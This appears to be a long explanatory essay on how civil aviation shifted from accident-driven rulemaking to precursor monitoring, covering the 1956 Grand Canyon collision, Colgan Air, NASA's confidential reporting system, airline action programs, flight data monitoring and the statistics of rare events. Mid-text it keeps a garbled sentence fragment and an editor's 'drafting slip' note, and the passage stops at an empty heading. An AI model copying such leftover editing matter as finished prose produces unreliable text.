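# How civil aviation came to look for hazards before crashes, and whether AI has comparable data

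## Why learning from accidents was no longer enough

Airlines, manufacturers, air traffic controllers and national regulators share the work of keeping civil aviation safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. For most of the industry's history, new safety rules came mainly from crashes. Investigators worked out why an aircraft had crashed, and regulators or legislators then changed the training, equipment or procedures involved.

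From the 1970s, the industry added programs to look for hazards in flights that end normally, partly because crashes kept exposing dangers that people in the industry already knew about. Another reason grew over time, as accidents became too rare to be useful for measurement. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing figures that put the fatal accident rate for commercial jets above 35 per million departures in 1959 and below five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* gives a rate of 0.09 per million flights for 2025.

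### The basic terms, on one landing

In a hypothetical landing, an airliner descends towards a short, wet runway with a tailwind. It crosses the start of the runway 20 knots too fast and touches down late, and the crew brake hard.

If the aircraft runs off the far end of the runway and its nose gear collapses, that is an accident, which means an event in aircraft operation that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is an event other than an accident that affects safety or could have affected it, such as a tyre bursting under braking while the aircraft stays on the runway. If the aircraft stops ten metres from the end with nothing broken, that is a near miss, which is an incident that could have become an accident.

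A hazard is a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident. Here the hazards are the wet surface, the short runway, the tailwind, and any habit among the local controllers of keeping arriving aircraft high for too long. These exist whether or not anyone is landing. A precursor is an observable event or condition that tends to come before a particular kind of accident and happens more often than the accident does. For example, crossing the start of the runway too fast is a precursor of running off the end. Most fast arrivals cause no injuries and leave no accident to investigate.

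A rate is a count of events divided by exposure, the number of flights, hours or uses over which the events are counted. Suppose that in one month, one airport logs 40 fast arrivals in 40,000 landings and another logs 20 in 5,000. The second airport has the bigger problem despite its smaller count, because its rate is one in 250 and the first airport's is one in 1,000.

### How a crash becomes a rule

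The collision that led to the creation of the FAA is the standard American example of rules made in response to an accident. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reports that TWA had planned to cruise at 19,000 feet and United at 21,000. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet to avoid turbulence, but controllers refused because the United flight was crossing at that height. The crew then asked for "1,000 on top", meaning a thousand feet above the cloud layer, which turned out to be 21,000 feet. The controllers agreed, and that clearance put the aircraft under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic.

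Two aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. About eighteen minutes earlier, a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports showing that both crews were at the same altitude and expected to cross the same line on the map at 10:31. He did not warn anyone. Both aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace, where his rules did not require him to.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents, concluded that "the pilots did not see each other in time to avoid the collision." It could not establish why, and its report contained no recommendations. Congress and the White House provided the remedy. *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983) reports that before the crash the Secretary of Commerce had thought $5 million ample for modernising the airways. The budget more than tripled in the year after the crash and then reached 25 times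 the original sum. The government bought long-range radars and planned a block of airspace where controllers would direct every flight. In May 1957 Edward Curtis, a presidential adviser appointed before the collision, recommended an independent aviation agency.

Even then, Congress did not create the Federal Aviation Agency until another midair collision killed more people, over Brunswick, Maryland, on 20 May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill for the agency the next day, with 33 co-sponsors. President Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, and the agency opened on 31 December, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. *Air Law*, a law-review article on the act, remarked that it had taken several major air tragedies to awaken Congress.

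People knew a lot about the risk of midair collisions before a large crash prompted the government to act. The FAA counts eighty midair collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955, none of them between two large airliners. Milner and Garonzik write that near misses sometimes reached half a dozen a day early in 1956. The White House had set up a study group after a collision over Cincinnati killed fifteen people, and in January 1956 the group reported that the risk of collision had reached critical proportions. Meanwhile the Commerce Department had cut the airway authority's staff back to its 1947 level, although passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. People had counted at least some of the precursors, but the government had no routine for turning such counts into money and rules without a large crash.

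Crashes are useful as a source of rules because nobody can dispute that they happened, investigations produce detailed accounts of their causes, and legislators will fund the remedies. This helps explain why the practice of basing rules on crashes continued after the newer programs began.

### Colgan Air: the old practice alongside the new

By 2009 American airlines had confidential reporting programs, routine analysis of flight recordings and a joint industry team choosing safety measures. On 12 February that year a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, went off. The captain responded wrongly, the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell on a house. Forty-nine people on board and one on the ground died. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* lists the captain's response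 as the probable cause, with contributing causes that included the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions.

Congress responded much as it had in the 1950s. Its *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* (2010) ordered new limits on pilots' duty hours to deal with fatigue and required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. First officers had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which takes 250 hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Boosts Aviation Safety with New Pilot Qualification Standards* (2013).

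These rules only loosely matched what had gone wrong in the crash. NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) report that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots, but that investigators could not determine how much it contributed. Both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), which wrote the certificate requirement into regulation, put the cost of the mandate at about $6.4 billion and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits." Credits for academic and military training reduced the cost by $2.3 billion. The agency had a better case for the parts it had designed itself, a new training course and a requirement that first officers qualify on the specific aircraft type. It expected these to cost $313 million and yield $577 million in safety benefits. Its evidence for them also came from accidents, 58 crashes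 over ten years that better-qualified pilots might have avoided.

The same act directed the FAA to help every scheduled airline set up a voluntary reporting program and a program for analysing flight recordings. It also directed the FAA to write a rule requiring safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. The NTSB had gone further, asking the FAA to make the analysis of flight recordings compulsory and to have airlines share the results with identities removed. The FAA issued the management-system rule in January 2015 as *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*. One crash thus produced both a traditional rule about pilots' hours and a legal mandate for programs meant to work without crashes. These programs supplemented accident-driven rulemaking and, in this case, depended on it for their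 authority.

### Too few accidents to count

If an airline has flown n flights without an accident, the usual 95% upper bound on its true accident rate is about 3/n per flight, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each flight has the same small probability p of an accident, independently of the others, the chance of no accidents in n flights is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so p is about 3/n.

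An airline with a million accident-free flights can therefore rule out, at that level of confidence, only rates above three per million. That rate is more than thirty times Airbus's worldwide figure for 2025. The airline would need 30 million accident-free flights to show that its rate was below one in ten million. The world's fleet of large Western-built jets made about 35 million flights in 2025.

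A record with a few accidents is not much more informative. Airbus's 2025 rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights rests on three accidents. If the yearly count varies only by chance, three accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.25. The rate also depends on which accidents are counted. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including it would have raised the rate to 0.11. Airbus warns against reading a trend into one year and relies on ten-year averages.

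Suppose a regulator introduces a measure that halves an accident rate of one in ten million flights. Even if the regulator knows the old rate exactly, it needs roughly 194 million flights to have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing one that did not happen. At the old rate, those flights would bring 19.4 accidents on average, with only a 5% chance of 12 or fewer. At the halved rate, they would bring 9.7 on average, with about an 82% chance of 12 or fewer. The world's jets would take five and a half years to make 194 million flights at 2025 traffic levels, and a country with ten million flights a year would take more than nineteen.

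In practice nobody knows the old rate exactly, so the regulator has to estimate it from accidents too. If the periods before and after the change are equal, it needs about 360 million flights in each, or about ten years of world traffic. Other things that affect safety also change over those twenty years. For example, the newest generation of jets, which flew 59% of flights in 2025, has a fatal accident rate about a third of the previous generation's, so a fall in the rate might be due more to new aircraft than to the measure being tested.

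A precursor that occurs once in a thousand flights is ten thousand times as frequent as the accident, so detecting the same proportional change takes one ten-thousandth as many flights. If the starting rate is known, 19,400 flights are enough to detect a halving. If it is unknown, the airline needs 36,000 flights before the change and as many after. An airline that makes a thousand flights a day could complete the first comparison in under three weeks and the second in about ten. The arithmetic behind this case for precursors is hard to fault, but these comparisons measure how often the precursor occurs, not how often accidents do.

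### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

To get from fewer precursors to fewer accidents takes a further assumption, which is that the two share causes. It helps to write it out:

accident rate = (precursor rate × chance that a precursor event ends in an accident) + rate of accidents that arise without the precursor

If fast arrivals occur once in a thousand flights and aircraft run off the end of the runway once in ten million, at most one fast arrival in ten thousand leads to an overrun. If an airline halves fast arrivals equally at every level of severity, overruns fall by half if they all begin with a fast arrival, and by a quarter if only half of them do. But if the airline halves fast arrivals by eliminating mild cases, while the few very fast arrivals on wet runways continue, overruns may hardly fall at all.

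The early form of the assumption came from factories. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that among 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers came to draw the 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle, and concluded that an organisation which prevents the many small events at the base will also prevent the rare disaster at the tip.

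Critics object that minor and major events often have different causes. The most common injuries at an airline might be strained backs among baggage handlers and scalds in the cabin, and an airline could eliminate both without making a midair collision less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed fifteen workers, and an independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. A fixed ratio of minor to major events also doesn't make sense across types of event, because a stumble on the aircraft steps is much less likely to be fatal than a collision between two airliners at 21,000 feet.

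I think is not how defenders of precursor work need to argue, however; they can give up the universal ratio and keep the method.

*(Drafting slip: delete the one-sentence paragraph above that begins "I think"; the text resumes here.)*

Defenders of precursor work can keep the method without the universal ratio if they tie each precursor to a specific type of accident. Fast arrivals then count as evidence about runway overruns, low airspeed on approach as evidence about loss of control, and lost separation between aircraft as evidence about midair collisions. Analysts can check each link against past accidents. Suppose half of all overruns followed a fast arrival, but only one arrival in a thousand was fast. A fast arrival would then be about a thousand times as likely as any other to end in an overrun. If fast arrivals were no more common before overruns than before ordinary landings, analysts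 should drop the precursor. This check requires accident investigations, which is one more reason the practice of investigating accidents survived.

Even when officials focus on the right type of accident, they can misjudge the circumstances in which it will happen. The near misses of early 1956 were warnings of a midair collision, and one followed. But Milner and Garonzik point out that it happened in good weather and in an uncrowded sky. An official who had attributed the near misses to congestion would probably have sent the first new radars somewhere else.

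The main American programs began over four decades:

| Year | Program | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA began collecting confidential reports, after the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 |
| 1995 | Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) | The FAA began a demonstration project on routine analysis of flight recordings |
| 1997 | Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Government and industry formed a joint team to choose safety measures, by the FAA's chronology |
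| 2007 | Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing | The FAA and airlines began pooling safety data |
| 2015 | Safety management systems | The FAA required them at scheduled airlines |
| 2024 | Safety management systems, extended | The FAA added commuter, on-demand and air tour operators and some manufacturers |

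## Getting people to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 hit a ridge in Virginia about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. This story is the usual explanation for why the United States has a confidential reporting system. It is mostly accurate, although people outside United had also seen the danger.

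### A warning six weeks early

TWA Flight 514 was heading for Washington National airport but diverted to Dulles because of high winds. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), a controller cleared it for the approach when it was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport. The captain took "cleared for the approach" to mean he could descend straight to 1,800 feet, the height on the side view of his approach chart, which covered only the last six miles. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch he was flying.

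The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum altitude during the descent. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the crew discussed it and concluded that their clearance overrode it. The captain believed that a controller with radar would have given him a height restriction if he needed one, while the controller believed that the crew were responsible for staying clear of the ground.

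In January 1974 United started an internal safety program that let pilots report incidents anonymously and promised not to punish them. In October a crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the approach to Dulles and had realised it only when they reviewed the flight after landing. United contacted the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so United decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice reminding them that "cleared for the approach" generally put them on their own.

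Linda Connell, who later directed the national reporting system, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Secret is safe* that United did tell the FAA, which replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. In the NTSB's version, which is closer in time and more specific, United spoke only to the tower.

But the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and listed the agency's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years as a contributing cause. A national reporting system might have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots, but the FAA would still have had to act on the reports it received.

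Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing also explained that the FAA heard so little from individual pilots and controllers because they were afraid of punishment. The witnesses recommended a reporting system with immunity for the person making the report.

### Why the FAA gave its program to NASA

The FAA tried this itself in the spring of 1975. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) allowed anyone to report a safety problem to the agency. If a person involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident. The FAA promised anonymity only on written request and "to the fullest extent permitted by law".

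AOPA says that the program had received no reports after six months. The immunity was broader than what pilots get today, so a lack of immunity can't explain this. People did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, whatever it promised. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) also reports that people who had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left some out. Most aviation organisations opposed the new program, and the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

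The FAA then turned to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots and whose Ames Research Center in California already studied human error in flying. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, so the six months without reports may include some weeks when everyone knew a replacement was coming. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes four principles behind the design of ASRS. Reporting is voluntary, because the system is meant to collect information that only the reporter may know. It is confidential, so NASA removes names and companies before it shares anything. It is non-punitive, so the FAA does not use the reports against the people who file them. The system is also independent, because NASA runs it even though the FAA pays for it. NASA bars ASRS analysts and managers from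 holding jobs with the FAA or airlines while they work on reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since copied the model, and some proposals for AI incident reporting draw on it.

The system's designers had planned for about 2,000 reports a year, but by 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain at Los Angeles nearly turns onto a closed stretch of pavement because she can't make out the markings. She fills in the NASA form online. Most of the form is for a description of what happened. A separate section, the identification strip, holds her name, address and telephone number.

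NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, then read it. Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) says they do this within three days, while NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, says within five working days. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. Otherwise the analysts classify it and look for other reports of the same event, such as one from a controller about the same wrong turn.

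They also decide whether anyone needs to know about the problem immediately. If so, NASA sends an alert message with the identifying details removed, either an alert bulletin or, for less urgent problems, a "for your information" notice. NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything, so the recipient decides whether to act. In 2023 it sent a notice about markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but that it would repaint and enlarge the X on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge.

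Other alerts go to organizations outside aviation. After pilots over the California desert reported that a solar power plant was shining blinding light into their cockpits, NASA's alert reached the state's energy commission. The plant eventually changed how it positioned its mirrors, and the complaints declined. The FAA had reviewed and approved the plant without catching the problem.

If an analyst selects the pilot's report for full analysis, he may phone her with questions. NASA then returns the identification strip to her as proof that she filed, keeps no copy of it, and destroys the original report. Analysts also remove details that could identify her from the narrative, such as the exact time, and often replace the name of an airport with "ZZZ".

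An account like hers might appear in *CALLBACK*, NASA's monthly newsletter, which prints excerpts for other pilots to learn from. It might also go into the public database, where anyone can search for similar events. But only about 7% of reports reach the online database, according to AOPA. At the time of AOPA's article, 28 full-time and part-time staff were handling more than 94,000 reports a year, so analysts had to be selective and chose the interesting ones. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify or validate reports.

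Alerts have become much rarer relative to reports. In the system's first quarter, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, or one for every 11 reports, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. Repeat reports of a known problem may not need new alerts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that NASA now overlooks more hazards.

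### What the immunity covers

People who report to ASRS have two protections, confidentiality and the waiver of penalties. Confidentiality covers the report itself. The FAA's regulations forbid it to use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn about the same event from a controller or from radar, and it can then open a case without the report, which is when the waiver matters.

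Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular, the agency will impose neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of the aviation statute that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
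- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found that the person committed a violation.
- The person can prove that they completed and sent a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke a rule, and if it does, she can't get another waiver for five years. She can keep filing reports during that time, and they stay confidential, but they won't protect her from a penalty if the FAA has its own evidence. The waiver does not mention revocation of a certificate, which is a heavier penalty than suspension.

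The wording about awareness dates from a 2011 revision. Before then, AOPA explains, a pilot might first hear of a problem when an FAA inspector called several weeks after the flight, when the 10-day deadline had already passed. Many officials accepted late reports anyway, and the revision formalized that practice.

The waiver was more generous when ASRS opened, because one person's report protected everybody involved in the event. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only confidentiality. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

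Pilots, controllers and business aviation groups objected. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory committee, cited a study of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA, of which only 175 matched a report. Congressman John Burton found that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA about them. These figures suggest that Bond overstated the damage, though 116 blocked cases is still a significant number compared with 324 completed ones. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that ASRS identified. This was a poor argument so soon after the TWA 514 crash, because the FAA had already known about the problem in that case too.

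The compromise limited the waiver to the person who files, made that person prove they had filed, and let the FAA record a violation. It also wrote confidentiality into regulation. Opponents had feared pilots would stop reporting if Bond abolished the waiver. Pilots kept reporting after the compromise, despite the large cut in immunity, and by 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year (Corrie, 1997, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Nobody has tested whether pilots would keep reporting with no immunity at all.

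### Company, controller and compulsory programs

Anonymity limits what people can learn from the reports. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the pilot any more questions. When analysts remove the airline's name, readers also can't see whether one airline has a much bigger problem than the others.

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) keeps that information by working inside one company. An employee's report goes to a review committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union. They try to agree on whether to accept the report and how to respond, which might mean extra training for the pilot or a change to a procedure. They reject cases that involve intentional disregard for safety, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The committee knows whose flight it was, so it can check its fix with the people involved. But the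 program relies on employees trusting their managers, and if each company reads only its own reports, one airline's warning doesn't reach the others, as happened with United's in October 1974.

Small operators also have too few reports to learn much alone, and a charter company might wait years to see the same problem twice. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a shared ASAP for these operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, fewer than four per member.

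The company programs now supply most of the reports NASA receives. Airlines forward copies of their employees' reports electronically, so pilots don't have to fill in two forms. NASA's *Supporting Statement* gives an expected total of about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, based on 2025 intake, with 107,100 of them coming through airlines. Other companies can then learn from an ASAP report, though they don't see its identifying details.

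Air traffic controllers have their own version, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which the FAA and the controllers' union set up in 2008. It also uses a joint review committee. The FAA both employs and regulates most American controllers, so ATSAP has no outside recipient like NASA, but the people who read the reports can change the procedures that controllers work under. ATSAP's agreement protects the controllers it covers, in place of the waiver in the FAA's circular. Hooey notes that NASA also receives copies of ATSAP reports. Controllers accounted for only 266 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, but there are far fewer controllers than pilots, so this small share is not evidence that they make fewer mistakes or hide more of them.

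In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. The regulation protects people who report honest mistakes, but not wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Compulsory reporting works best for events that leave other evidence, such as an engine failure, because an employee who keeps quiet risks being found out. It works worst for errors such as a misread chart that the pilot corrects before anyone notices. A fixed list also leaves out hazards that its drafters did not think of. The EU therefore requires voluntary systems alongside the compulsory one.

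American operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, but these rules cover much less than the European list. *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, goes too far in claiming that the United States has no compulsory scheme. It also claims that ASRS partly fills the gap. Charles Billings, one of the NASA researchers who founded ASRS, opposed compulsory reporting. His opposition makes sense, because a frightened employee can comply with the letter of the rule and leave out whatever matters most.

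### Why more reports need not mean more danger

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It says it now generally gets over 10,000 a month, although it received fewer in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of that February's reports, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. Ten years earlier NASA was receiving fewer than 8,000 reports a month, but the increase does not show that flying has become more dangerous.

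Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, and its crews stray from their assigned altitude on 400 of them. In the first year the crews report one deviation in ten, so the airline receives 40 reports. In the second year it puts the reporting form on their tablets, and they report one in five, so it receives 80. An analyst who divides reports by flights would see the rate double from 4 to 8 per 10,000 flights, though the true rate was 40 in both years. Even if better training had cut the deviations to 300 in the second year, reports would still have risen to 60.

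A simple equation shows where the comparison goes wrong, if each event produces at most one report:

reports = flights × events per flight × share of events reported

Dividing by flights corrects for only the first term. The share of events that people report can change with the reporting form, the union's advice, a recent crash in the news or the fear of discipline. It probably also differs by type of event. The waiver gives a pilot a strong reason to report an altitude deviation that a controller saw, and a weaker one to report poor lighting on a taxiway. Still, about 42% of reports involve no infraction, according to AOPA. The accident rate also depends on how often these events end in accidents, which the number of reports doesn't show.

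Real report counts are just as hard to interpret. ASRS intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Reports to the ACSF's program fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The ACSF offered several explanations, including the end of winter weather, better safety and lower participation. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, considered lower participation more likely because ASRS intake had stayed high. That is weak evidence, since most ASRS reports come from large airlines and the ACSF's members are small operators. Increases are ambiguous too. The ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* attributes the rise in recorded drone incursions since 2014 to both more drones and better reporting.

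An analyst can separate these explanations only with a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as one made from radar or flight recordings. Billings thought the value of incident reports lay in their narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". A single good account can show that a chart is misleading, even if nobody knows how many pilots it has misled.

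### How programs break down

A joint program lasts only as long as its members agree on discipline. American Airlines' ASAP, one of the first, began in 1994. The pilots' part of it lapsed in October 2008 after the airline and the pilots' union failed to agree on renewal terms. They disagreed mainly about protection from company discipline. Until the parties restored it in 2009, pilots could still report to NASA, but NASA's waiver binds only the FAA, so the airline could still discipline them. The airline also lost its joint process for investigating reports from its own crews.

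Lawsuits also threaten reporting, because a crash victim's lawyer can ask for any identifiable reports a company keeps. American courts have disagreed on whether the company must hand them over. In 1997 a federal court in Florida, hearing claims over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, recognised a limited privilege for the airline's ASAP material. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky declined to recognise one for Comair, whose crew had taken off from the wrong runway at Lexington in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people. The families have a serious case for disclosure, because such reports may show what an airline knew before a crash. But pilots will write less if they expect their reports to be used in court. NASA largely avoids the problem by not keeping names or original reports.

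Slow analysis can make a candid report useless. In 1979 Bond complained that much of the data from ASRS was nearly a year old. An FAA and NASA evaluation in the 1990s again found that the system needed improvement, and Corrie identified the limits of immunity and confidentiality as the main constraint on progress. The rules on immunity and confidentiality encourage people to report, but they also make the reports harder to follow up.

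At today's screening speeds, the United crew's report would have been screened roughly five weeks before the TWA crash. That is enough time to send an alert, and perhaps to change a procedure if somebody treats the alert as urgent, but often nobody does. Aerossurance gives the example of the Boeing 747. Two incidents, the first in 1972, had shown that a crew could take off with the flaps on the front of the wing retracted, and a fatal accident of the same kind followed. Pilots had likewise reported close calls with helicopters before the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. Billings argued that organisations often had plenty of signals already but had never agreed on how strong a signal should be before they acted, so under-reporting might not be the critical problem.

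## Monitoring routine flights and pooling the data

A flight recorder captures a fast approach whether or not the crew report it. Most of the world calls the routine analysis of these recordings flight data monitoring, and American airlines call it flight operational quality assurance (FOQA).

A few European airlines, including the predecessors of British Airways, were already monitoring routine flights in the 1960s, about thirty years before the FAA's demonstration project. Since 2005 the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, have required a monitoring program for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes. That includes nearly all jet airliners and the type of turboprop involved in the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo. But the United States did not make the programs compulsory, and Colgan had no working program at the time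 of the crash. The FAA still describes FOQA as voluntary.

### From the recorder to a trend

The process starts with sensors on the aircraft. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024), by a committee that advises the US government, lists the data an airliner's recorder usually stores, including speed, acceleration, pitch and roll, the pilots' control inputs, some autopilot settings, engine thrust, fuel, and the wind and temperature outside.

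The airline then has to get the data off the aircraft. The crash-protected recorder that investigators look for in wreckage is awkward to download every day, so airlines usually add a quick access recorder, which stores similar data on a removable card or transmits it after landing. Even so, one airline told the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General that it captured only 60 to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to do the downloads (*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, 2013).

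Software searches the downloaded data for events that the airline has defined. Most are exceedances, in which a recorded value passes a preset limit. Airlines often set more than one limit for the same event, so that, for example, ten knots too fast counts as minor and twenty as serious. They also need different definitions for each type of aircraft, because a normal approach speed for one type may be dangerously slow for another.

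An analyst then checks whether each event is real. A faulty sensor can produce an impossible speed reading, and a crew can pass a limit for a good reason. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, the agency's guidance to airlines, gives the example of an aircraft that moves far from the radio beam for one runway because it is crossing over to land on a parallel one.

Analysts count the events that remain after this check and compare them over time and by airport, runway and aircraft type. Members of the National Academies committee knew of cases in which airlines had traced exceedances to particular flight instructors. An airline would struggle to find that problem from voluntary reports, because pilots who fly as they were taught have no reason to think they made a mistake.

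Recordings are much better at showing what an aircraft did than why, so someone has to ask the crew. American airlines usually hide the pilots' names from everyone except a gatekeeper, who is typically a pilot chosen by the union. If analysts want to know why a crew descended steeply, the gatekeeper calls the crew and passes on their explanation without their names. This lets the airline ask follow-up questions and stops managers from using the recordings to find pilots to discipline.

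### Protecting the recordings

Pilots had reason to worry about a program that records every flight. Unlike an ASRS report, in which a pilot chooses to describe one mistake, a year of recordings covers every mistake the aircraft's sensors can detect.

The FAA did not write protection for these recordings into regulation until October 2001, six years after its demonstration project began. Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use recordings from an approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA aggregate data, according to FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program* (2020). As with ASRS, the FAA can still act on other evidence of the same mistake.

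A separate order, the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003), keeps the information from the public. The amended version (FAA, 2022) covers both the data that revealed a bad trend and the specific measures that an airline tells the agency it has taken to correct it. This probably makes airlines more willing to share, but passengers and outside researchers can't check whether an airline acted on what it found.

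### A month of approaches

An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at about the right speed and set up for landing early enough that the crew need only small corrections. Unstable approaches can lead to runway overruns and hard landings, so most airlines monitor them.

Suppose an airline checks every approach at 1,000 feet above the runway. It flags any that break one of these limits, which are illustrative and simpler than an airline's real ones:

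- Airspeed is between 5 knots below and 10 knots above the target.
- The aircraft is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.
- It is within one dot, on the cockpit display, of the radio beams that mark the descent path and the runway centreline.
- The landing gear is down and the flaps are in the landing position.

Three approaches might look like this:

| At 1,000 feet | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C |
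|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to target | 4 knots fast | 18 knots fast | 6 knots fast |
| Descent rate, feet per minute | 720 | 1,250 | 780 |
| Distance from descent path | 0.2 dots | 1.3 dots high | 0.3 dots |
| Distance from centreline | 0.1 dots | 0.4 dots | 2.5 dots |
| Gear and flaps | Set | Flaps not set | Set |
| Result | Stable | Unstable | Flagged, then rejected |

Approach A is within every limit. Approach B is too fast, too high and descending too steeply, and its flaps aren't set for landing. The software also flags approach C because it is far from the centreline, but the analyst finds that the controller had cleared it to switch to the parallel runway, so the deviation doesn't count.

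Suppose the airline makes 12,000 approaches in a month and gets usable recordings of 10,000. The software flags 340 approaches, and analysts reject 40. That leaves 300 unstable approaches, or 30 per 1,000 recorded approaches. Dividing by all 12,000 would give 25 per 1,000, which is too low because nobody examined the other 2,000.

The rate also depends on the limits. If the airline cuts the permitted excess speed from 10 knots to 5, it might find 400 unstable approaches in the same recordings, and its rate would rise to 40 per 1,000. The airline can avoid being misled by applying the new limit to last year's recordings too. It can't do the same with voluntary reports, because it can't go back and collect the ones that nobody filed.

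### Why measuring unstable approaches didn't stop them

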